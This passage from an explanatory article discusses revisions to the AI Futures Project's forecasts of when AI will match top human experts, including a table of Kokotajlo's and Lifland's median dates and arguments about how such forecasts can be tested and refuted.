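Such revisions take time, and the AI Futures Project's second-quarter update did not appear until mid-August. They also give readers more numbers to confuse. The project complained that newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can be well before the median, so that comparison can suggest a delay even if the forecast has not changed. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described one revision as "backpedaling".

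### Can a forecast that keeps changing be wrong?

A forecast whose date moves with the evidence can still be tested if each dated version is kept, because evidence can count against a fixed version. If only the latest version exists, critics can rightly object that no evidence will ever count against it. The August version gave less than a 4 per cent chance to what METR reported three months later, and its makers said it had been wrong.

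Other changes do make the AI Futures Project's forecasts harder to test. In August it began forecasting what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, so it could attribute a missed date to a government-imposed slowdown. It also dropped some older predictions when it graded *AI 2027* again, so part of the rise in its estimate of the pace, from 65 to about 75 per cent, may come from grading a different set of predictions.

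A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters react too slowly to new data, because if they already expect to raise a probability next month, they should raise it now. The table shows the two forecasters' medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
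| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's median moved earlier at every revision from 2021 to April 2025, by 29 years in all, which looks as if he was reacting too slowly. Both forecasters then moved later and, in 2026, earlier again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise thinks the November updates mostly correct earlier failures to update. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

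If an event hasn't happened by its median forecast date, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because half of all outcomes should fall after the median. Forecasts are easier to refute when they include intermediate predictions. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but asks for a more precise definition and for intermediate predictions. Lifland and colleagues could make their own forecast easier to refute by publishing how fast they expect AI progress to be in each quarter of 2027, and by defining in advance what would count as a deliberate slowdown.
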